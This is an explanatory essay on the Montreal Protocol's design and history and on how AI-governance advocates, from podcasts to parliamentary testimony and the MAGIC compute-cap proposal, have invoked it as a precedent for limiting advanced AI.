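# Calls for a Montreal Protocol for AI and what their authors meant

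## What the ozone treaty required and how it was tightened

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to cut the production and consumption of a short list of industrial chemicals by fixed dates. Every country has since joined it. The parties (the member states and the European Union) have tightened it many times. It began by halving the use of five gases and went on to end nearly all use of them and of several other families of chemicals. Since about 2018, campaigners, researchers and policy institutes have cited it as a model for governing artificial intelligence. Some of them want its dated limits, and others want only its expert panels, its trade penalties or its fund.

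### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, very roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs the sun's ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more ultraviolet reaches the ground. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the results.

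Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents because they do not burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. That stability is also the trouble. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, so over some years it drifts up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

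Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to react again. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it. Halons, a related family common in fire extinguishers, carry bromine, which destroys ozone in the same way but more efficiently. Both families stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer keeps thinning, or fails to recover, long after production stops.

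The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this as a hypothesis in 1974. A UN conference adopted a research plan in March 1977, and treaty negotiations began in 1981, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on UN environmental talks. The negotiations produced the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. It committed states to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange, but did not require them to reduce their use of any substance. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987.

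### What governments agreed in 1987

The original text is shorter and milder than its reputation suggests. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), the British government's edition, lists eight chemicals in two groups: five CFCs (numbers 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons. Each has an ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The value is 0.6 for CFC-115, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon-1301.

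To get a country's "calculated level" of production for a group of substances, multiply the tonnes produced of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential and add the results. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 of CFC-113 had a calculated production of 180. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. The limits apply to the total for each group, so each government could choose which CFC to give up first but could not offset halons against CFCs.

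For the five CFCs the treaty set three steps, each measured against a country's own 1986 level:

- from 1 July 1989, no more than the 1986 level
- from 1 July 1993, no more than 80 per cent of it
- from 1 July 1998, no more than 50 per cent of it

The 1987 treaty required countries to cut CFCs to half the 1986 level, though its preamble named their elimination as the "ultimate objective". The parties could cancel the last step of the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for two thirds of their combined consumption. Halons were only frozen at the 1986 level, from 1992. Production could also exceed the limits by 10 to 15 per cent of the 1986 level, to supply developing countries or to let one country's plants take over another's quota.

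Some of the treaty's other clauses were stricter than its schedule. No state could join with reservations, which would have exempted it from particular articles. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties that together made up two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so a group of willing but minor users could not have brought it into force alone. It met that condition in time to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

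### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the treaty in two ways, one of which is an adjustment to the cuts for a chemical already on the list. They must base an adjustment on an expert assessment, circulate the proposal six months ahead and try for consensus, voting only as a last resort. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment put to a vote needed two thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the heaviest users a great deal of weight. The present rule appears in a consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes changes up to 2018. It keeps the two-thirds requirement but replaces the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among all the others.

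Once adopted, an adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice goes out. No parliament has to ratify it, and a party that voted against it can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

Controlling a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which changes the treaty itself. An amendment enters into force only after a set number of parties have ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. Governments can therefore speed up an existing phase-out in months, but extending the treaty to new chemicals can take many years.

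The parties have never used the voting rule. In July 2026, IISD reports, the treaty's executive secretary hoped that a dispute over committee seats would not go to a vote, since that would be the first under the Protocol. The parties settled it by acclamation. Every adjustment so far has therefore been adopted by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped persuade reluctant states, but no one knows whether a large country would carry out cuts that the others had imposed on it.

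### Trade with states outside the treaty

If only some countries limit production, factories may move to others. Article 4 addresses this with non-party trade measures, which bar or restrict trade in controlled goods with states that have not joined. The 1987 version introduced these measures in stages. From 1990, each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. By 1992, the parties were to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those too. By 1994, they were to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which would have affected much more ordinary trade. Parties also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and not provide new subsidies or credits for them.

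From 1993, the treaty's original rules barred developing countries from exporting the chemicals themselves to non-parties. Other parties could still do so, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party used up a tonne of the seller's domestic allowance. Later amendments banned all parties from exporting to non-parties.

A non-party can go on trading if the parties find that it fully complies with the cuts and it has submitted data to show this, so the trade penalty applies to states that do not make the cuts, not simply to those that have not signed. Under the consolidated text, a state also counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a government that belongs to the Protocol but stays out of an amendment can lose its trade in the chemicals that amendment covers.

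Staying out of the treaty becomes more costly as more countries join, because the market outside it shrinks. The treaty's universal membership is consistent with this, but countries may also have joined because of the money on offer or the ozone hole itself.

The parties can also use trade restrictions to penalize a member that breaks the rules. The non-compliance procedure dates from 1992, but according to IISD, the parties did not suspend a member's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred trade with North Korea in one family of chemicals, HCFCs.

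### The delay for developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs and expected to need more, above all for refrigeration. Article 5 let those consuming less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year delay every step by ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. The original treaty was vague about financial help. It committed the parties to "facilitate" aid, credits and access to substitutes.

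At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties replaced that promise with an institution, the Multilateral Fund. It pays the agreed incremental costs of complying, meaning what a developing country spends to meet the cuts beyond what it would have spent otherwise. The typical case is converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Contributions must come on top of existing aid, and the parties refill the fund every three years.

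The amended treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" their receiving financial help and technology. If a developing country cannot meet a target because that help fell short, it may notify the Secretariat, and the parties may not open non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the case. The richer parties therefore cannot easily let the fund shrink and still hold developing countries to the schedule.

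The parties regularly dispute how much money is enough. In 2023 they agreed on the largest refill so far, just under $1 billion. For 2027–2029 the treaty's expert panel put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). At the preparatory talks in July 2026, Australia and the United States argued that the previous refill far exceeded what developing countries needed, while China, Indonesia and others wanted the sum to match the panel's estimate. In November the parties settled on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier rounds. The size of the carry-over gives the donors' argument some support, but it does not show that the panel is wrong about the coming years, when developing countries must finish one phase-out and begin another set of cuts.

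### The assessment panels

Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of reports from expert panels. There are three of these assessment panels:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems.
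- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP, covers substitutes, costs, and methods for destroying old stocks. It also produces the estimates for the fund.

TEAP is a small body with specialist committees under it. It has 21 members from 12 countries, with co-chairs from the United States, Colombia and the United Kingdom (TEAP, 2026). The scientific assessment is a much larger undertaking, written and reviewed by hundreds of scientists. A timetable published by NOAA (the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration) for the 2026 edition includes two rounds of drafts, an outside review and a week-long meeting in Geneva to settle the summary.

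The panels advise and the parties decide. What distinguishes them from an ordinary advisory committee is their place in the procedure: the treaty says adjustments are to rest on these assessments, so each report arrives at a body that can change the legal limits within about a year. The scientific panel can also raise matters on its own account, since its co-chairs bring emerging issues to the parties' meetings, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, which sponsors the assessment jointly with the UN Environment Programme.)

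### From a halving to a phase-out, and on to the substitutes

In London in 1990, the parties adjusted the treaty to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a full phase-out by 2000, and amended it to cover ten more CFCs and two chlorine solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the phase-out dates for industrial countries forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. They also set up the committee that examines breaches, and added controls on methyl bromide, a fumigant, and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs).

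HCFCs were themselves a replacement for CFCs. They contain chlorine, but most of it never reaches the stratosphere because the molecules break down lower in the atmosphere. The parties treated them as a stopgap: from 1996 each was to try to confine them to uses for which nothing better was available. Industry's next replacement was hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which have no chlorine and do no harm to ozone. (Whether companies such as DuPont had substitutes in hand before the treaty, or developed them because of it, is a separate argument.)

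HFCs created a different problem because they are very strong greenhouse gases, so the parties amended the Protocol in Kigali in 2016 to cover them. Totals are calculated as in 1987, but with global warming potential in place of ozone-depleting potential, which gives a figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Most industrial countries had to cut to 90 per cent of their baseline in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2024, and must reach 30 per cent in 2029 and 15 per cent in 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024, and a second group freezes in 2028. This is a phase-down rather than a phase-out, as no country has to reach zero.

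| Chemicals | Year the parties added them | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original CFCs | 1987 | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| Halons | 1987 | Zero from 1994 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | 1992 | Zero from 2020, with a small allowance, mainly for servicing old equipment, to 2030 | Zero from 2030, with a similar allowance to 2040 |
| Methyl bromide | 1992 | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 2015 |
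| HFCs | 2016 | 15 per cent of baseline from 2036 | 20 per cent from 2045, or 15 per cent from 2047 |

Most of these zero limits allow exceptions for uses that the parties agree are essential or, for methyl bromide, critical. The methyl bromide limits do not apply to fumigation of goods in quarantine or before shipment.

### Where things stand in 2026

The Protocol and the Vienna Convention each have 198 parties. All but one have ratified the four amendments of the 1990s, and 173 have ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. The treaty's executive secretary told the parties in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Early results on HFCs are encouraging. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment*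 (2026). The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) repeats this figure.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was small and closed early, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC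 News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the greater loss to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

The HFC-23 emissions that governments report also do not match the amounts scientists infer from measurements of the air. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical plants, and the Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. In November 2026 the parties responded to this mismatch by asking for more analysis and encouraging states to share their data voluntarily.

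The more serious problem for ozone is how the treaty defines production. The 1987 text counted everything a country produced, minus what it destroyed. A later amendment also subtracted any quantity used up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for making another chemical. Parties have to report these quantities, but the treaty does not limit them. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), this exemption assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of feedstock would leak and that production for this purpose would decline. They found that neither assumption has held. The leaks could delay the recovery of ozone over the mid-latitudes by seven years, according to *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026), a summary of the work by the trade publication Refindustry. The 99.5 per cent figure is therefore best read as a share of the uses that the treaty restricts.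 The parties would have to agree on new controls to close the gap, but a group of them that discussed feedstocks in November 2025 could not reach agreement, IISD (2025) reported.

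## Who has compared AI with the ozone layer since 2018, and to show what

Most people who cite the ozone treaty in arguments about AI give it a sentence or a short paragraph. They use it to show that governments can act together against a common danger, then call for something that borrows little from its design. A few draw on its panels, its measurable targets or the way it grew from a modest start. Writers who want a model for an AI treaty look to nuclear weapons much more often.

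### The comparisons in date order

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) drew lessons for AI from the history of trade, climate and other international bodies. It used the Montreal Protocol as an example of what goes wrong when no central body has authority over overlapping treaties. For decades the protocol had encouraged the use of HFCs despite their effect on the climate, so what governments agreed in the ozone talks worked against their aims in the climate talks.

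In September 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies, gave its annual award to three people behind the ozone treaty. They were Joseph Farman, whose team found the ozone hole, Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who helped explain it, and Stephen Andersen, who founded the treaty's technology panel. The announcement, *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021), does not mention AI. It presents the treaty as evidence that countries can solve an environmental problem together without giving up prosperity.

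The comparison with AI became explicit in October 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a new international body to halt unchecked development of advanced AI, cited the CFC phase-out as a precedent. On Ozone Day in September 2024, Tom Dlal posted a short celebration of the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write. Commenters argued over whether the treaty holds any lesson for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, briefly explains that the treaty worked because scientists agreed on the risk, alternative technologies existed, and poorer countries received money and technology. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes.

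The longest treatment came in September 2025, when Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin interviewed Solomon on *Your Undivided Attention*, their podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. The episode, "The Crisis That United Humanity", runs 51 minutes and is mostly about ozone. Harris told listeners they could imagine "something like a Montreal Protocol for AI". He said many countries are building AI through private companies that are in a hurry, share little information and lack even a common vocabulary for the risks. He had in mind the treaty's expert reports and its ability to get governments and companies to agree on standards. He did not propose a cap or a schedule of cuts.

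Also in September 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) used ozone loss, not the treaty, as a historical parallel.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and advises the campaign group ControlAI, opened his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 1 December 2025 with the ozone hole. According to the transcript, the House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), he told MPs that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed both a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, in the middle of the Cold War, "and the rest of the world followed". He then asked Canada to recognise superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks) as an extinction risk, to begin negotiating an international ban on it, and to prevent anyone from developing it in Canada.

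One MP, Mr Hardy, picked up the comparison and asked what would get governments to intervene as quickly as possible. Leahy replied that governments should stop superintelligence first and then regulate the technologies that lead to it, but he did not return to the ozone treaty. His colleague Gabriel Alfour described possible rules modelled on the controls on nuclear, biological and chemical materials. Conjecture therefore used the ozone treaty as a reason to believe an agreement was possible, but not as a model for its rules.

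Several more comparisons appeared in 2026. Josephine Schwab draws lessons from the Montreal Protocol's design, such as using capability thresholds to decide whether a company may deploy a model. An anonymous Canadian petition, *The Godfathers of AI are warning the world*, cites the protocol as a reason for Canada to call a summit. An essay in the magazine Meer names the protocol once, in a list of five treaties that dealt with threats too large for a few countries to handle alone.

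| Date | Source | Space given to ozone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cihon and colleagues | A few sentences | Warning about treaties that undercut each other |
| October 2023 | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | A few sentences | Precedent for a halt |
| September 2024 | Dlal | A short exchange | Whether restraint is feasible |
| August 2025 | *The AI Risk Spectrum* | A short passage | Conditions for cooperation |
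| September 2025 | Your Undivided Attention | Most of 51 minutes | Evidence that the AI race is not inevitable |
| September 2025 | Chin | One historical example among several | A kind of harm |
| December 2025 | Leahy, in the House of Commons | Two paragraphs | Precedent for a ban |
| 2026 | Schwab | Specific design lessons | Thresholds for deployment |
| 2026 | *The Godfathers of AI are warning the world* | One of two examples | Case for a Canadian summit |
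| 2026 | Meer | One name in a list | Threats that need many countries |

Of these ten, only the podcast discusses ozone at length, and only the podcast and Schwab draw specific lessons for AI policy from the treaty's design. Two others give ozone about a line, and the remaining six give it anywhere from a few sentences to a few paragraphs.

Some of the short versions also make the agreement look faster and wider than it was. The Center for Humane Technology writes on the page for its podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The UN has 193 members, 198 is the number of parties to the treaty today, and Solomon says in the episode that about 25 countries joined at first. Leahy wrote that the 1987 treaty was to "prohibit and phase out" CFCs, but that year's text only required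 countries to halve them. These errors matter for anyone who wants a quick global ban on some kind of AI, because the treaty began as a weaker agreement among fewer states and only later required a phase-out.

### Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched only for nuclear comparisons, so that count doesn't measure how common they are relative to other kinds. But Hatz also looked at existing surveys of AI proposals and concluded that nuclear models appear dominant, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe or international security. The main exceptions were measures such as the EU's AI Act, which borrows from product safety law.

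The better-known calls of the past few years fit that description:

- In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon lent his support, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
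- *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty to limit the computation used in training AI, takes principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- Fadi Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, added the internet and DNA research to the nuclear example.
- The columnist Martin Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, wanted a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China.
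- Mary Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol but is mostly about weapons. Its references also include the 1922 Washington naval treaty, the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, and the strategic arms treaties of 1991 and 2010.

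Hatz explains the preference by pointing out that nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, that its worst effects would affect whole societies, and that two rival powers led the race to develop it. CFCs had civilian uses and many countries made them, but no government thought it might lose a war by giving them up. A campaigner who worries mainly about a race between the United States and China therefore has good reason to begin with arms control.

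The nuclear record is less encouraging as an example of agreement, though. Hatz describes how researchers have interpreted the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have locked in the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other, and it divides states into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not have them. The ozone treaty put every country on a path to the same kind of limits, with later deadlines and a fund for poorer countries. That makes it the more attractive model for a government that is behind in AI and fears a deal that would keep it behind.

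Writers sometimes cite nuclear weapons when the ozone treaty would support their case better. Philippe Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, called for a global agreement on AI limits and offered as proof the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain that record as well as any treaty does. Fauchet also worried that any AI standard would need revisiting within a year or two. The ozone treaty has an adjustment procedure for this purpose, so it is more relevant to that problem than the record on nuclear weapons.

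Ana Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, took another environmental treaty, the 2015 climate agreement, as a model because AI is changing faster than laws and institutions can absorb. Governments have quite different obligations under the Paris and Montreal treaties. According to Cihon and colleagues, the Paris negotiators settled for a system of "pledge and review" with few legal obligations, largely so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The country's latest withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. A Paris Agreement for AI would be easier for governments to join and to leave than a Montreal Protocol for AI.

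### The claim that restraint is possible

The most modest use of the ozone treaty, and the easiest to defend, is as a counterexample to the claim that no one can slow AI down. Many people believe this because they think AI is too profitable and that any company or country that held back would lose to one that did not. If they mean that no profitable technology can be slowed, a single counterexample refutes the claim, and it does not have to resemble AI in every respect.

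CFCs are a fair candidate. One of the podcast's hosts, citing Solomon's book, said that 2.9 billion spray cans were sold in the United States in 1973, in a business worth about $3 billion, and that refrigeration and air conditioning were worth about $5.5 billion more. Solomon recalled perhaps a dozen manufacturers worldwide, all big, influential chemical companies. A country that acted alone also put its own producers at a disadvantage. When American consumers turned away from spray cans in the 1970s, European producers took market share from American ones. Governments still reached an agreement, during the Cold War, and went on to end nearly all the uses they had restricted.

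The hosts also told the story to counter the belief that an industry's course is inevitable. If everyone in the industry believes this, they argued, nobody looks for another course, and so the industry stays on the same one. The ozone example can weaken that belief even if AI turns out to be a much harder problem. Hatz makes a related point about the nuclear literature, in which even the failed Baruch Plan has helped researchers to treat bold proposals as respectable. A treaty that succeeded should help at least as much. Many others appeal to history without naming a treaty. The journalist Maria Ressa, in a statement for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, cited only history in support of cooperation against "irreversible, borderless threats".

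The ozone treaty is a counterexample to the claim that states are incapable of restraint, but most informed pessimists about AI don't claim that. They think restraint is unlikely in this case because the rewards are so large, and the treaty should change their minds only to the extent that CFCs and AI are alike. Solomon herself was doubtful. She told Harris and Raskin that public demand might be the big difference, since Americans had stopped buying spray cans before any treaty existed, and she was not sure anything would have happened without that demand. She thought AI companies are looking at enormous sums of money, but said of the chemical companies that "there just wasn't a big positive for them in staying in the game".

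That remark weakens the modest argument more than the hosts acknowledged. If CFCs no longer mattered much to their makers by 1987, the treaty is poor evidence that states can restrain a technology while it is highly profitable. The European producers' case is better evidence, since they were still gaining customers when the talks began.

Solomon and the hosts agreed more about starting small. Solomon described the original protocol as little more than a freeze, but said it got engineers from different companies talking to each other and made later cuts possible. One host suggested that the world might need hundreds of such first-step treaties. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would similarly start with general principles and add protocols later. But the 1987 protocol already included dated cuts, so the Vienna Convention is the better example of a basic framework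 to build on.

In an exchange on Ozone Day in 2024, Dlal called the treaty one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was heavily concentrated, it had very few plants, and substitutes were easy to adopt. The commenter thought people were wrong to take hope from the ozone case for climate change, AI or biosecurity.

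The writer replied that the AI industry is heavily concentrated too. Only a handful of companies, all in one country, had the most advanced models, and a government could "fairly easily" pause most of their work for a while. The writer was careful not to recommend a pause or claim that one would make AI safe. The point was that big problems can be more manageable than they look if the political will exists.

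This slightly oversimplified the industry even then, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Chinese companies were already releasing models not far behind the American ones. Still, concentration does make restraint easier. Inspectors can watch a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones, and the ozone negotiators benefited from dealing with about a dozen producers. The reply answered the objection's points about concentration and the number of plants, but not its point about substitutes. A company that gave up CFCs could sell another coolant, but it is not clear what an AI company would sell in place of its most advanced model.

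A pause "for a little while" is also very different from what the ozone treaty did. One government might manage a short pause by giving orders to a few firms, but a lasting limit has to deal with firms that do not exist yet, in countries that never agreed to it. That is why the ozone treaty needed trade measures against countries that had not joined and money for new members.

The essay in *Meer* also questions whether countries keep their promises. It says they are much better at making pacts than at keeping them, and that few of some 30 treaties on nuclear weapons are still in force. The ozone treaty is an unusually strong counterexample, because after nearly four decades its parties have carried out most of what they agreed to.

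### The Canadian appeal for an emergency summit

The petition that cites the Montreal Protocol contains three requests to the Canadian Parliament: call an emergency global summit on AI governance, make AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause, and set up a national body to deal with AI's effects on workers. It lists the summit first and labels it "most urgent".

The petition's standing is uncertain. Its website lists well-known people who have warned about AI but names no author or organisation, and it had not yet reached 1,000 signatures. An official e-petition to the House of Commons needs a member of Parliament to authorise it, and this one names none. Another page of the site, *The Wheel*, refers to "Five Demands", but the main page has three. The petition is separate from ControlAI's campaign in Canada, which has the support of named MPs. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls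 for an international prohibition on superintelligence, a much more specific request than a summit.

Unlike the other comparisons, the petition uses the ozone treaty only as a precedent for who should convene talks. Its organisers argue that the United States and China are locked in a race and so cannot convene the talks to end it, which means someone else must. They say Canada has twice stepped in where the biggest powers were unable to, with the 1987 ozone treaty and the ban on landmines that states signed in Ottawa ten years later. The institution they have in mind is comparable to the IAEA, the nuclear agency.

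The petition says Canada "hosted" Montreal and "convened" Ottawa, which reflects the difference between hosting a negotiation and leading one. But Canada did more in 1987 than provide the venue. It belonged to the Toronto Group, which also included the United States, Norway, Sweden and Finland and had pressed for cuts in CFCs for several years. The main resistance came from the European Community, which preferred a cap on production capacity.

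But that group included the United States, so the claim about the biggest powers is wrong. In 1987 a middle power worked alongside a superpower that already wanted a deal. The United States was one of the world's largest producers of CFCs, and it went into the final negotiations arguing for an eventual phase-out. Solomon, too, remembers it as "always an influential player", under growing pressure at home from companies that were losing ground to their European rivals. The treaty's consumption threshold for entering into force would also have been very hard to reach without the Americans.

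The Ottawa landmine treaty fits the petition's story much better. Canada took the landmine question out of a deadlocked UN forum and finished a treaty with the states that were willing, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Cihon and colleagues had this in mind when they noted that the powerful states leading in AI had already proved reluctant over landmines and cyberwarfare. A landmine treaty without the great powers still does a lot of good, because each country that joins stops laying mines, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

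So neither precedent shows a middle power bringing unwilling great powers to an agreement. Another witness before a House of Commons committee made a more careful version of the Canadian case, urging Canada to lead global talks and lay the groundwork for a treaty that the United States and China "might sign when the crisis hits". The ozone history gives this some support, because when British scientists reported the ozone hole, governments had been negotiating for four years and had a convention to attach a protocol to. Canada could prepare in this way, but it would achieve little unless the two countries came to want an agreement for their own reasons.

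### Ozone loss as a kind of harm

Chin uses ozone depletion as a historical parallel to one of six catastrophic risks from AI, not as an example of diplomacy. The risks include cyberattacks, a gradual loss of human control and environmental damage. The paper traces how each could develop from a first hazard to actual harm, then discusses how it resembles and differs from a historical case.

Chin sorts risks by several properties, some of which describe CFCs well. One is reach, and a risk is external when the damage extends beyond the people involved in causing it. Another is whether the harm comes from a single source or from many parties whose separate contributions no one can untangle. People who used spray cans did no measurable damage individually, but together they thinned the ozone layer over people who had never owned one. Some of the harms that people fear from AI could build up in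 the same way, without an accident or an attacker.

Near the end of the podcast, Solomon suggested a test of this kind, which is to ask how hard a mistake is to undo. Lead stays in the environment forever and CFCs last a long time, so both called for more caution than a problem people can reverse quickly. One of the hosts concluded that society should do much more analysis in advance wherever harm is easier to cause than to repair.

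A reader can accept this comparison and reject the one about treaties, or the reverse. Damage from AI might be as diffuse and as slow to reverse as damage to the ozone layer but far harder to negotiate over. AI has mixed results on Solomon's test. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) and people have copied them, it cannot get them back.

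## Calls for a binding halt or phase-down

Most people who want legal limits on AI want governments to completely stop the training of ever larger general-purpose models. Some cite the Montreal Protocol, mainly for encouragement, but they take most of their proposed rules from arms control.

A compute cap is a legal upper limit on the computation used to train a model, usually expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over and over, and the total FLOP used is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. GPT-4 was the first model to need more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

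### MAGIC and the safer substitute

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an October 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a single international laboratory to do all the world's most advanced AI research. It suggested that governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. Training GPT-4 had used more than ten times that much compute, so the ban would have prevented companies from training another model on that scale.

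Enforcement would start with the cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers and already track the size of the jobs they run. Governments would order them to refuse any job above the limit, and would check that other governments were doing the same. Later, governments would add a directory of advanced chips and restrict chip exports to states that didn't join or broke the rules. The three authors expected better methods to let developers do more with the same amount of computation, so they wanted the limit to fall over time.

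At the end, they cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It moved the world from CFCs to "safer HFC technology", they write, and AI could make a similar move. They propose two counterparts to HFCs. One is narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single job such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, which anyone could continue to develop. The other is a new kind of general-purpose AI whose limits engineers would know in advance. The laboratory would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and rework them until it could prove them safe. It would then slowly make them more capable, but would stop and wait if the proof failed.

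Neither narrow AI systems nor safer general-purpose ones are much like a replacement coolant. A refrigerator that runs on a different gas still keeps food cold, but a system that reads scans can't replace a general assistant. Safer general-purpose systems would do the same job, but nobody has built them. The MAGIC proposal concedes that there is little evidence for such designs so far, and that those on offer could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power. Leaded petrol, which the proposal mentions in a footnote, is a better parallel. Unleaded petrol was less competitive at first, and it replaced leaded petrol because governments restricted the leaded kind. MAGIC needs roughly the same thing to happen with safer AI, although refiners already knew how to make unleaded petrol.

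Work on the substitute could also make the original problem worse, a risk that chemists looking for a new coolant did not face. One route to safer AI is to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model. Anyone who learned how to do that could use the same method to make the largest models far more capable, so the authors want the laboratory to vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states.

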